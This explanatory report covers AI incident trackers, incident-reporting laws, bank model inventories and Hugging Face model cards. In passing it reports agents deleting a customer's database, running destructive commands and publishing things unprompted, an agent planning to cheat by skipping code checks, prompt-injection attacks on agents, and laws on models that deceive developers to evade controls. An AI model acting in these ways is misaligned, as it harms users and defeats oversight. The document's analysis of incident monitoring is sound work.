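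The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, two of the best-known trackers, both rely on press reports but process them very differently. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database in mid-2026. The OECD's monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

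By then the AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit incidents they happen to read about, although some set up keyword alerts. Because editors sort the submissions by hand, they can add a lawsuit filed a year after a death to the original entry.

The OECD's monitor takes groups of related articles from a news service and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. It links articles only if they appear within about four days of each other, so it may count a later lawsuit over the same event as a second incident. It also includes stories about general trends.

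Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The search returned 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories, three individual cases remained.

The AI Incident Database returned 12 matches for the same year. Six described individual cases, three described safety tests and three were roundups of many events. Two of the roundups covered so many people that the estimated number of harmful events in the 12 entries was between 10,014 and 110,025, compared with an estimate of two for 2024.

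AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies, is a hand-curated list that also accepts submissions from the public. AIAAIC's definition covers events that could cause harm as well as those that did, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database and adds labels for cause, type of risk and severity. The newest of the five, described in *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), covers only AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as running code or sending email.

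| Tracker | How it finds cases | Who or what merges duplicates | Labels | Latest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Submissions, mostly news articles | Editors | Basic facts for nearly all entries, optional classifications for some | 1,460 incidents (mid-2026) |
| OECD monitor | Automatic news feed | Software, within a four-day window | Harm, severity, people affected, place | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (mid-2026) |
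| AIAAIC | Public sources and submissions | Curators | Risk, harm, sector, system, governance | Hundreds of entries (2025) |
| MIT tracker | AI Incident Database | Editors of that database | Cause, type of risk, severity | 1,366 incidents (March 2026) |
| Agent Incident Registry | 17 kinds of source | One curator, with software suggesting matches | How the agent failed and whether anyone was harmed | 487 records (September 2026) |

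Merging is difficult even for careful editors. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) use the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal as an example. The scandal could count as one incident or as thousands, one for each family, and nobody can say exactly when it began or ended. Any total count of AI incidents depends on many such decisions.

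Labels are less complete than the basic facts. Of the more than 750 incidents in the AI Incident Database in 2024, editors and researchers had classified 214 by type of harm and 188 by technical cause. The database now hosts several classification schemes, but Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody had applied any of them to the whole database.

Software has partly filled this gap. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an October 2025 copy in which a language model had classified all 1,200 incidents under MIT's taxonomies. Every incident therefore has labels, but they may be wrong, because the model, like a human editor, usually has only news reports to go on. People also disagree about labels. When Mengesha and colleagues compared a language model with a few human raters, it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each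 other.

### Why a count is not a rate

As with pilots' reports to NASA, the number of recorded AI incidents may rise only because people, in this case mostly journalists, report more of them. It may also rise because more people are using AI or because the systems have become more dangerous.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these causes for chatbots and self-harm. They estimated that Americans sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024, and that the chatbot responded badly in 2.4 million of them. For 2025, they estimated about 12 million such conversations and 4 million bad responses. The number of bad responses rose by two-thirds, while the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to 33%.

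These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot. Allowing for this uncertainty, the researchers' model gave a 59% probability that use had grown while the risk per conversation fell, and about 10% that the risk had risen. Even so, the example shows that trackers can greatly undercount a problem. Neither tracker had more than about a dozen distinct entries on something that may have happened millions of times, mostly in private.

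Self-driving cars provide a rare chance to check a tracker against a compulsory record. Companies that test them on California's roads must report every collision to the state within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database's entries for January 2019 to February 2025. The database had at most four incidents in any month, while the state's records had up to 22 collisions.

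The tracker did not show whether collisions were becoming more common, because its monthly incident counts barely moved with the number of collisions companies reported. It could have shown the trend while catching only a fifth of the collisions, if that share had stayed the same each month. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.12, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect step and 0 that they were unrelated. The tracker had no incidents in 54% of the months, although companies reported at least one collision in every month.

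The comparison is not exact, because the database's figures seem to include crashes outside California and crashes involving Teslas with a human supervising. A delay in news coverage does not explain the mismatch, because shifting one series by up to six months either way raised the correlation only to 0.2.

An incident has to pass six steps to be included in a tracker. Someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record the incident and tell someone else about it. The tracker then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition. As a hypothetical example, if 70% of cases passed each step, about 12% would be included.

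Trackers miss some kinds of incidents more often than others. They are likely to record a chatbot's shocking reply to an American user, especially if it spreads on social media. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. None of its victims can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the problem.

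### Who reads the trackers

When McGregor launched the AI Incident Database in 2020, he expected product managers, risk officers, engineers and researchers to use it. A manager planning a video service for children could find the case of YouTube Kids recommending unsuitable videos and write requirements to prevent the same problem. An engineer working on image recognition for cars could read about a camera system in China that flagged a woman for jaywalking because her picture was on the side of a bus, then add pictures of people to the car's safety tests.

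Most published evidence of use comes from that fourth group. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) lists studies that used the database to examine software bugs, the monitoring of AI systems and security threats, often to develop or check a taxonomy. An undergraduate machine-learning course also used it, and afterwards the students understood AI harms better and were more concerned about them.

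Richards and colleagues accept that the database has fallen short of its original aim, because news stories rarely contain enough technical detail for a developer to avoid the same mistake. They describe one exception, a study of the self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Its author could identify 24 sources of risk because public investigators had published detailed reports on the crash, but most AI incidents never get that kind of investigation.

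This evidence probably overstates the share of users who are researchers, because researchers publish papers, while an engineer who searches the database before a launch leaves no public trace. McGregor (2026) wrote in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that the work had helped thousands of researchers, educators and engineers, but did not say how many belonged to each group. Product managers may well use the database, but there is no good evidence that many do.

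Journalists use the database, sometimes with more confidence than the data allows. In 2026 its blog said that fraud using deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made fakes of real people, had become "a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian* ran a story whose headline credited a "study". McGregor counts the coverage as one of the database's achievements, but Abraham and colleagues, in a paper he co-wrote, treat it more as a warning about how much weight people give such statements.

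Between January and April 2026, Mengesha and colleagues consulted 42 people who work on AI risk, 31 by video and 11 in writing. They included bankers, consultants, academics, campaigners and government staff. People in many of these fields said they kept up with incidents through news alerts, personal contacts and occasional searches. Compliance teams at financial firms relied on news links shared informally. Many professionals therefore learn about incidents from the same press coverage that the trackers draw on, so they are unlikely to know about the cases the trackers miss.

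Some people, including those who test AI systems for safety, said that incident trends would be of little practical use to them. For the testers, this is because their priorities depend on what a new model can do and when it will launch. These testers are similar to the engineers McGregor had in mind in 2020.

The researchers also surveyed 44 people, 29 of whom had taken part in the consultations. After hearing that each question takes one to two hours, about 80% said they would have time to apply the researchers' monitoring methods themselves. About 95% said they would use other people's results if they could trust them.

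These answers show interest in a method for analysing incidents, not use of a tracker at work. It is easy to tell researchers that their idea is useful, and people who agree to a survey on incident monitoring probably care about it more than most. The survey is also unclear about how much people need help. Mengesha and colleagues report that respondents found knowing which risks are increasing one of their two hardest tasks, but on the scale as printed, 23 of the 44 rated it easy or very easy and only 13 rated it hard or very hard. The scale's labels may be reversed.

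Early interest has been a poor guide to adoption before. Before he published the database, McGregor received requests to collaborate from large accounting, consulting and law firms, which he took as a sign of strong adoption. By 2026 he was writing that the network of companies and governments he had hoped would share incidents had not formed. A count of the product requirements or safety tests that cite an incident by its number would be better evidence that people use the database in their work.

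The current state of the AI Incident Database depends more on volunteers, editors and press coverage than on people using it in their work. Laws and audits also have little influence on it, because nobody is required to submit anything.

### A tracker built for writing tests

The Agent Incident Registry is closer to a working tool. Kumar and colleagues built it so that people who test AI agents could compare their tests with real failures. That purpose determined what each record contains. For example, the registry separates harm that happened, such as a Replit agent deleting a customer's database, from harm that someone showed was possible. An email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data counts as possible harm because researchers demonstrated the attack, but nobody has documented a customer harmed by it.

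The team searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and other incident trackers, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. Each record must have a working link to a source and a word-for-word quotation that supports it. The team set aside another 52 leads that lacked such support. These rules make it easy to check where a record came from, but a quotation doesn't prove that the source's claim is true.

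Kumar and colleagues then used the registry to examine InjecAgent, a set of security tests for agents. InjecAgent combines 17 tools an agent might use with 62 attacks, which gives 1,054 test cases. Every case tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The registry, however, has 92 failures that involved no attacker, and 87 of them did real harm. Some agents ran destructive commands, and others published things without being told to. A developer who relied only on InjecAgent would not find out whether an agent might delete a database without an attacker.

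InjecAgent is designed to test prompt injection, so this isn't a fault in it. The researchers also found that its cases correspond to only three of the 12 kinds of system in the registry, but that number depends on how they matched the test tools to real products. The finding about attackers is more reliable because every InjecAgent case includes an attacker.

The comparison shows how a record of incidents can help someone decide what to test, which is how McGregor hoped engineers would use his database. So far, the registry's only known users are its creators, Kumar and colleagues, who are using its records to generate attack scenarios for their own testing of agents. This gives them a reason to fix errors they find. But when they froze the data in September 2026, outsiders had no way to get an error fixed independently of the researchers' employer. A process for this was planned but not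 yet running.

That separation matters because the employer, the software company Anaconda, sells security products for AI agents and could gain from a long list of agent failures, or from evidence that existing tests miss them. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this conflict of interest. Others can use the published data and quotations to check the records, but they would have more trouble finding cases the team left out.

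The registry also relies heavily on a few sources. Kumar and colleagues did much of their analysis on 336 records in which a generative AI agent took the harmful or risky action itself. A single website, run by an independent researcher, was the first source for 75 of these, and ten websites together supplied 170, or just over half. Real harm occurred in 24% of the 336 cases, but the figure would be 31% without the largest website and 40% without the top ten. The percentage reflects who publishes more than how dangerous agents are, because security researchers mostly report weaknesses before anyone gets hurt.

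Some fields that test writers would want remain empty. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show whether a safeguard worked, and the agent's level of access to its tools is unknown in every record. These fields would be among the first to improve if using the records for practical work were enough to keep them complete, but curators can't fill in facts that no public source contains.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would need to explain a failure, including logs of the agent's actions, details of the system and its tools, and the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). In one test at OpenAI, the chain of thought showed that an agent planned to cheat by skipping checks on its code. Public trackers rarely have this material because it is often sensitive and is held by the companies that build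 or run the agents.

### Why companies do not contribute

McGregor attributes companies' silence to the risk that a written record of harm can be used against them in court. To win damages for an injury, a person has to show that harm occurred. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery. An honest internal report on how and why a product hurt someone would be very useful to the person suing.

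The risk has grown recently. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, while roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits awaited the outcome. Character.AI has settled a case over a teenager's suicide, and OpenAI faces a growing number of lawsuits. According to McGregor, many companies collect "incident analogues" instead, such as user complaints, bug reports and notes on flaws in a model. Engineers can use these to fix a product without anyone calling the event an incident or a harm.

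The explanation is plausible, but McGregor bases it on his experience advising companies and governments, not on company documents or a survey. The choice of words also only partly protects a company, because a court can order it to hand over complaints and bug reports too. Those records usually lack the company's own conclusion about who was harmed and why.

A simpler explanation is that companies gain almost nothing from contributing to trackers. Grudin found the same problem with shared calendars, where one person does the work and another benefits. Software vendors do publish their security flaws, despite the possible embarrassment, because customers need to know what to patch and the vendor needs an identifier for its announcement. A company that describes an AI failure in a public tracker gets no comparable benefit, and its competitors may learn from the mistake.

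The trackers' experience doesn't show which explanation matters more. The AI Incident Database began recording companies' public responses to incidents in 2023, and by March 2025 only 5.8% of the incidents added since then had a response. Because the harm was already public, a response would reveal less than a new report would, but a lawyer could still quote it. A company might also see little point in answering a database that few of its customers read. Fear of lawsuits doesn't stop every company from responding, since Replit did so after its agent deleted the customer's database.

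Unclear definitions are a weaker explanation for unreported incidents. Sidhu and colleagues show that official definitions differ on whether a near miss counts and how to count one fault that affects many people. This helps explain why trackers have such different totals, but not why a company would fail to report an obvious case, such as a chatbot that encouraged a suicide. Definitions matter more once a law requires reports, because lawyers need to know exactly what the company must disclose.

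Some companies may not know about the harm. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were faults in a company's own service, and harm that builds up slowly among the public would be even harder to detect.

California's collision reports suggest that legal requirements can overcome companies' reluctance to report. Companies file them despite the risk of lawsuits because the state requires them and penalises those that don't. A better test of McGregor's explanation would be to protect reports from use in court, much as American rules protect pilots who report their own mistakes, and change nothing else. If companies then began to share incidents, liability was probably the main obstacle, but if they didn't, the lack of any benefit would look more important.

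### What the law makes companies report

Three laws require some AI companies to report incidents, but none requires anyone to publish the reports. The EU's AI Act covers the broadest range of harms. Companies must tell national authorities about any "serious incident" involving a high-risk system. These incidents include a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Near misses generally don't count. Companies have two days to report an infrastructure disruption, ten to report a death and 15 to report most other incidents.

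This duty covers only high-risk systems, so it may produce few reports until the postponed high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027. Developers of general-purpose models that the act treats as a systemic risk have a separate duty to report to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the two sets of reports go to different bodies and that nobody has to combine them.

California's SB 53 applies only to a handful of developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI models. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency-services office, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the definition requires serious harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. But even without such harm, a developer must report a model that deceives the developer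 to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly increases the risk of a catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and uses the same definition. An earlier version would have tied reporting to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Probably neither state's law would have covered the PocketOS deletion, since nobody died or was injured and the loss was far from catastrophic.

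The public can't see these reports, so outside users can't find errors in them, and the trackers will gain little directly. Regulators could still check the trackers against the reports, as Abraham and colleagues did with California's collision reports. If companies had reported 50 deaths and only ten of them were in the AI Incident Database, officials could roughly estimate how much the press misses and publish that figure without naming anyone.

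Congress may override the state laws. A bipartisan House proposal reported in June could affect both SB 53 and the RAISE Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). In July, two of the lawmakers behind it, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on frontier AI with the word "reporting" in its title. The House sent it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*).

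Another U.S. House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would come close to testing McGregor's explanation. It would require certain developers to report to the Department of Commerce. According to PYMNTS, they would have seven days after discovering a dangerous incident, such as a model trying to evade human oversight. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *HR9477*, material created only to prepare a report could not be used against the developer in court. Developers could also face fines of up to $2 million a day for each violation. The protection would not cover emails and logs that existed before the report, so a company might still hesitate to write down what went wrong. And because the bill combines protection with fines, an increase in reports would not show which of the two had caused it.

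H.R. 9333, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, takes a voluntary approach. Its sponsors compare it to the National Vulnerability Database in *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, from the Office of Rep. Deborah Ross. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would have NIST create a national database of AI flaws or adapt an existing one. A flaw would qualify even if it had harmed no one, so a company could report one without admitting to an injury.

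For incidents, the bill would only require NIST to bring together companies, researchers and others to agree on definitions, consider whether tracking would be useful and worth the cost, and report to Congress within three years. The bill provides no money for any of this work, although NIST already lacks the staff to complete its records of ordinary software flaws. A voluntary AI database could face a similar backlog if many companies contributed, or stay nearly empty if few did.

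The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9333 and nine other AI bills, according to its statement, *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. After committee approval, a bill still needs votes in the full House and the Senate. A similar bill cleared the same committee in September 2024, five days after its introduction, but Open States' page on the *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) lists no further action.

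## Which parts of a model's record do people fill in and update?

A model registry describes the model itself, unlike an incident tracker, which describes what went wrong with an AI system. Inside a company, the registry is part of the software. It stores every version of a model and a pointer to the approved one, and services load whichever version it points to when they start. People can also download models from public sites such as Hugging Face, but the model card there is text for people to read.

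Suppose a lender approves version 8 of a credit-scoring model, but someone types 18 into the pointer by mistake. Version 18 doesn't exist, so the service can't start, loan applications stop, and engineers fix the pointer within minutes. Now suppose the model card says version 8 suits applicants of all ages, although it was trained only on data from people over 25. The service starts normally. If it refuses a 19-year-old a loan, nobody has a reason to connect the refusal to the error on the card.

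The software checks only that a model loads, so it does not catch every wrong pointer. If the pointer names version 7, which still works, the service will start and the lender may not notice the error for weeks. Someone still has to check that the model is the approved one.

### What banks record about their models

Banks keep inventories of the models they use to price loans, calculate capital or detect fraud. Risk managers use these inventories to decide which models to test, and bank supervisors also take an interest in them, so the inventories serve both risk management and compliance.

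Deloitte's *EMEA Model Risk Management Survey* (2025) covered the model inventories of 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa. Three-quarters of the banks said their inventory included at least 75% of their models, and 86% said it included at least half. True coverage is probably lower, because a bank can't count models it has overlooked. Large banks stored an average of 63 fields for each model and small banks 30, but these averages don't show how many of the fields are correct.

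About a quarter of the banks still used Excel to manage model risk. No service loads its model from these spreadsheets, so they can go out of date without stopping anything. The share of banks that had built their own tools rose from 24% in 2023 to 40%, but over a third of banks said their tools did not fully support automation or monitoring.

Banks also have to search for models missing from their inventories. In a survey of model-risk staff by the American industry association ProSight (2026), 62% said their institutions surveyed the whole organisation every year to find new models and verify the inventory. These yearly checks are closer to an audit than to correction through daily use.

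In April 2026, the US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced guidance from 2011. It describes keeping such an inventory as "common industry practice". It also says that supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from the guidance, although they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets and does not cover generative AI or AI agents.

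The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance jointly with other agencies. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC said the agencies planned to request information about banks' use of AI. Later that year, it published a framework for examiners on banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", which includes a part on documentation (OCC, 2026).

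*Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, covers banks that have permission to calculate capital requirements with their own models. According to the National Law Review, these banks should maintain a comprehensive inventory of their models. KPMG (2026) listed fixing shortcomings against these principles among the year's priorities for banks.

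The difference between the two countries could eventually show why banks maintain their inventories. If American banks keep theirs as complete as before, they probably need them for their own work. If the American inventories get worse while the British ones don't, supervision was probably a major reason banks maintained them. The comparison would require measuring coverage the same way in both countries, and earlier surveys that rely on banks' own estimates would be a poor baseline.

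AI may be the first test of this. In ProSight's survey, which came before the new guidance, 59% of respondents said their institutions recorded AI systems in a separate inventory, up from 14% a year earlier. Of the respondents, 42% said their institutions never validated the systems in that inventory, and another 38% said they did so only sometimes. Being listed therefore doesn't mean anyone has checked the system or its entry.

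Banks also struggle to document models they buy. Only 2% of ProSight's respondents said vendors did very well or extremely well at describing the hidden workings of their products. When documentation was poor, 84% asked the vendor for more, but 96% had not ended any vendor relationship over such problems in three years. A vendor has little reason to provide the information if its customers stay anyway.

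### What model cards contain

About a third of the models on Hugging Face have no model card. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models and found that 67% had one. The share was almost the same in December 2025, when a count reported by Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, found no documentation file for 753,881 of 2,305,649 models (33%).

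A model card can contain very little information. The median card in Laufer and colleagues' data had about 238 words, and the shortest had 11 characters. Bajcsy and Keyrouz had to discard 14 enormous documentation files because the files contained the numbers that make up a model instead of a description of it.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, found a model card for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models they studied. The contents varied more, as 85% of the models had a licence and 75% had safety-specific fields, but only 21% had an acceptable use policy, which lists what people may not do with a model.

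In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) rated 100 Hugging Face cards on whether they gave details about each topic, only mentioned it or left it out.

| Topic | Cards that at least mention it | Who is likely to need it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, computing needs and test scores | Over 90% for each | Anyone choosing or running the model |
| Safety evaluation | About 65% | Auditors and developers of public products |
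| Bias and fairness | About 60% | Auditors and developers whose products affect people |
| Uses to avoid | About 60% | Developers with an unusual purpose |
| Interpretability (how the model reaches its answers) | About 20% | Researchers and auditors |

The technical topics also had the most detail, while cards often mentioned safety and bias only superficially. Chae and colleagues describe the same weakness. A typical warning is that a model "may generate harmful content," with no account of how anyone tested it or when it failed. The safety section is filled in, but a developer can't use it to decide whether a product is safe.

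Every model in Mamirov and colleagues' sample had a card, so their percentages would be lower for Hugging Face as a whole. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 159,000 models, of which only 18% had information about bias, 32% had a specified licence and 14% had disclosed training data.

The pattern fits the idea that people fill in the fields they work with. To run a model, a developer needs to know how much memory it requires, but not how it treats different groups of people. The pattern could also arise because some fields take less effort to fill in. The people who trained a model already know its architecture, whereas a safety evaluation takes time, skill and money.

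Training data is an exception, since effort alone does not explain well why developers leave it out. They usually know at least roughly what data they used, and naming it takes much less work than running a safety test, yet they disclosed it for few of the 159,000 models. Some developers may fear copyright claims or want to keep their data secret. A field can therefore stay empty even when the developer knows the answer and users want it.

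Readers may not find the right information even when a card contains it. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names in the 100 cards, including 97 for information about how to use a model. A person can work out that two headings mean the same thing, but software that searches for one exact heading will miss the others.

A licence is easy to find and fill in, but it can still be wrong. Many models on Hugging Face are derivatives, which are modified versions of someone else's model, often trained further on new data. Laufer and colleagues compared licences in 320,065 pairs of parent and derivative models and found that the licence had changed in 15% of them. Most changes were from a restrictive licence to a looser one.

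For example, the licence for Google's Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. Developers of derivatives most often replaced it with the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, neither of which has that requirement. Some of these changes may breach the original terms, but the model runs just as well under the wrong licence. A company might discover the problem only when its lawyers check or someone complains.

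### Popular models have longer cards

If use improves documentation, popular models should have better cards. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 66,909 Hugging Face models as of 28 February 2026. It classed a model as popular if it was in the top 10% by downloads over the previous 30 days, and unpopular if it was in the bottom 80%. It repeated the comparison using likes, which logged-in users give.

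When popularity was measured by downloads, the median card had 451 words for popular models and 234 for unpopular ones. When it was measured by likes, the medians were 483 and 240. Popular models' cards also had more code examples and more links to papers and GitHub. But the groups overlapped a great deal. By downloads, a randomly chosen popular model would have a longer card than a randomly chosen unpopular one about 65% of the time.

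The comparison leaves out most models on Hugging Face. Wu and colleagues excluded models with fewer than two likes, which removed 93% of those that had passed their earlier checks on age and size. Even the "unpopular" models had attracted some attention, so the study provides little evidence about the many models that nobody seems to use.

The longer cards have three plausible explanations. Good documentation may attract users, because someone who finds a working code example can try the model in minutes. Users may also prompt better documentation by asking questions that the model's developer then answers on the card. Or documentation and popularity may rise together without either causing the other, because a large developer may have both a well-known name, which brings downloads, and staff who write long cards.

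Wu and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right, because they saw each card only once. A popular model's 450-word card could have been that long at release or grown after thousands of people downloaded the model. They also did not control for a developer's reputation beyond broad categories such as company or university.

One of their results suggests that these broad categories are not the whole explanation. They trained software to predict popularity from 26 features, including card length, file layout and model size. Given one popular and one unpopular model, the software correctly identified which had more downloads 88% of the time for models from companies and 84% for those from universities. But "company" covers both Google and a three-person start-up, and the software also used features other than documentation, such as model size.

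Configuration files, task labels and the names of software libraries, which help programs find and load a model, showed a slightly different pattern. They were somewhat more common among heavily downloaded models, but the differences were smaller when Wu and colleagues measured popularity by likes. Downloads include automatic requests from programs, which need these details, while likes come from people. This fits the first explanation, at least for details that make a model easier to load, although the differences were small by either measure.

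Popularity seems to have much less to do with safety information. Among the 500 models that Chae and colleagues studied, downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety-related keywords a card contained. The developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google contained many such keywords, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few, even though Qwen accounted for 19% of the models studied.

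This suggests that a developer's policies and habits influence what its cards say about safety more than the number of users does. But all 500 models were already very popular, so the study could have missed a difference between popular models and obscure ones. It also counted keywords, so a card scores higher for repeating a standard warning, whether or not the warning is true.

Wu and colleagues read 18 popular cards and found text about intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them. They did not measure safety sections across their whole dataset or read a matching set of unpopular cards, and the 18 were unusually long, with a median of over 1,000 words. So we don't know whether the extra words on popular cards are mostly about safety or mostly about installation.

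### How cards change

Few studies have followed the same cards over time, which would be a better way to choose among the explanations. *When Models Meet Users* summarises two studies of how developers maintain models on Hugging Face. One found that most changes were improvements to working models. The other found that, later in a model's life, a larger share of changes were to its documentation and configuration rather than to the model itself.

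So developers do return to the documentation after release, but a count of changes gives a corrected spelling mistake the same weight as a new warning about bias. Mamirov and colleagues write that major updates to models rarely lead to updated documentation, but they rated their 100 cards only once, so their ratings can't confirm this. A stronger study would check each card's dated history to see whether the limitations section changed after a new version of the model, a surge in downloads or a user's complaint.

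Laufer and colleagues instead studied changes from a model to its derivatives. On average, a parent model's card was about twice as long as its derivative's. About 30% of derivatives had cards with wording such as "automatically generated", which suggests that the software used to modify the model also wrote at least part of the card.

A derivative model's card can reasonably be shorter than its parent's if it links to the parent's card and explains what changed, but it is a problem if the derivative keeps the parent's bias and its card omits the warning. Laufer and colleagues measured the cards' length but not which warnings they kept, so the shorter cards could reflect either case.

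They also found that models with known parents or derivatives nearly always had cards, while models without known relatives often lacked them. This may be partly because developers on Hugging Face name a model's parent in a block of data at the top of its card, so a derivative with no card would usually appear to have no relatives. Some models without cards are probably derivatives whose origins nobody can trace from the site.

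### What developers and users want from a card

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 producers, who publish language models on Hugging Face, and 95 consumers, who use Hugging Face models in their own software. Only about 7% of invited producers and 5% of invited consumers took part. The answers may not represent everyone, because people who care about documentation or have had trouble with it may have been more likely to respond.

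The survey asked both groups to choose their three main worries about reusing someone else's model.

| Worry | Producers | Consumers |
|---|---|---|
| The model performs worse than claimed | 32% | 42% |
| Documentation is incomplete or unclear | 18% | 32% |
| The model's answers contain hidden bias | 32% | 20% |
| The model or its code has a security flaw | 22% | 19% |

Consumers worried most about whether a model would work as described. Only one in five chose hidden bias, a smaller share than among producers. This helps explain why consumers press developers harder for accurate test scores and instructions than for descriptions of bias.

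Producers and consumers also expect to find information in different places. Most producers (68%) put training settings in the README, the main text file that accompanies a model, while 42% of consumers expected them in a separate configuration file. Ajibode and colleagues report a similar mismatch for test scores, which 65% of producers put in the README and 38% of consumers expected in the model card. On Hugging Face, however, the README is the model card, so the mismatch over test scores may only reflect different names for the same file. The mismatch over training settings looks real.

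Lack of time was the main reason producers gave for incomplete documentation. About 64% said deadlines often or always got in the way, and 38% said the same of the technical difficulty of recording everything. Far fewer blamed secrecy, with 13% saying proprietary data was often or always an obstacle and the same share naming competition. These answers suggest that many gaps exist because producers didn't have time to fill them, though producers may be reluctant to admit to secrecy.

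Another 28% said there was always or often little demand for detailed documentation. Consumers may encourage this belief, because when a card lacks something they need, they search GitHub and research papers, ask other users, test the model themselves or switch to another one. One consumer described looking for "a better-documented alternative".

These workarounds solve the consumer's problem but often leave the card unchanged, because reporting a gap, like reporting a faulty security advisory, mainly helps the next reader. If a consumer switches to another model, the producer may see one fewer download but won't learn why. Questions on a public forum help others more, since the producer might read them and update the card, as happened after the tweet about DistilBERT's bias.

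Consumers also tend to read a card only when they are choosing a model. A company building a homework helper for children might study the safety section before it picks a model, then not open the card again for a year, but its software may read the version pointer every time it starts. Auditors and safety testers need the safety fields more regularly, but they are a small share of the people who use models, and many of them will want to run their own tests anyway.

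Producers and consumers favoured different improvements. Producers' top choices were standard model names, stricter version numbers and a diagram of how models descend from one another. One said clear names would mean "I can stop bugging my coworkers" about where they had stored the latest version. Consumers preferred a compulsory model card template and a requirement to disclose which models and data a model depends on. As with Grudin's shared calendars, the consumers' choices would give producers more work and mostly benefit other people.

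### Generated cards and bills of materials

Producers blame a lack of time, so software that writes the cards for them could help. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) gave a language model the files and papers for 48 Hugging Face models and asked it to write their cards. It wrote 26 cards (54%) that were entirely correct, and half of the rest had errors in at most one section. The errors included speculation and citations that did not support the text.

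The software's sections on caveats and recommendations, which a cautious user might need most, were less similar to the original cards than its factual sections were. The software also depended heavily on having a research paper about the model, which an obscure model with no card probably lacks. Toma and colleagues chose popular models whose existing cards had at least 1,000 words, so the software had unusually good material to work from.

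Newer language models would probably make fewer mistakes, but they still couldn't report the result of a safety test that nobody had run. They might make the gap harder to see by filling the section with plausible general warnings. A generated card with the words "no safety evaluation available" would be more useful, because readers would know they need to test the model themselves.

Rearranging existing text is easier. Toma and colleagues also had a language model move the contents of the same 48 cards into a standard template. It misplaced material in only 1.9% of sections, but the median card lost 4.5% of its separate pieces of information. A language model could therefore help standardize the dozens of different headings that Mamirov and colleagues found, if someone checks for missing information.

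Software can also inspect cards cheaply. Mamirov and colleagues spent less than $3 using language models to search for public documentation on 50 models and score how complete it was. At that price, Hugging Face or a regulator could check a model's documentation after every new version. But the scores depend on how much detail the developer has published, so a detailed false statement could score well.

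An AI bill of materials is a software-readable list of what went into a model, such as its base model, datasets and software libraries. If researchers found that someone had planted harmful examples in a dataset, a company could search its lists for every model trained on that dataset, much as a scanner searches for software with a known flaw. That would give security staff a practical use for facts about a model's origins, which are now often scattered across papers and web pages.

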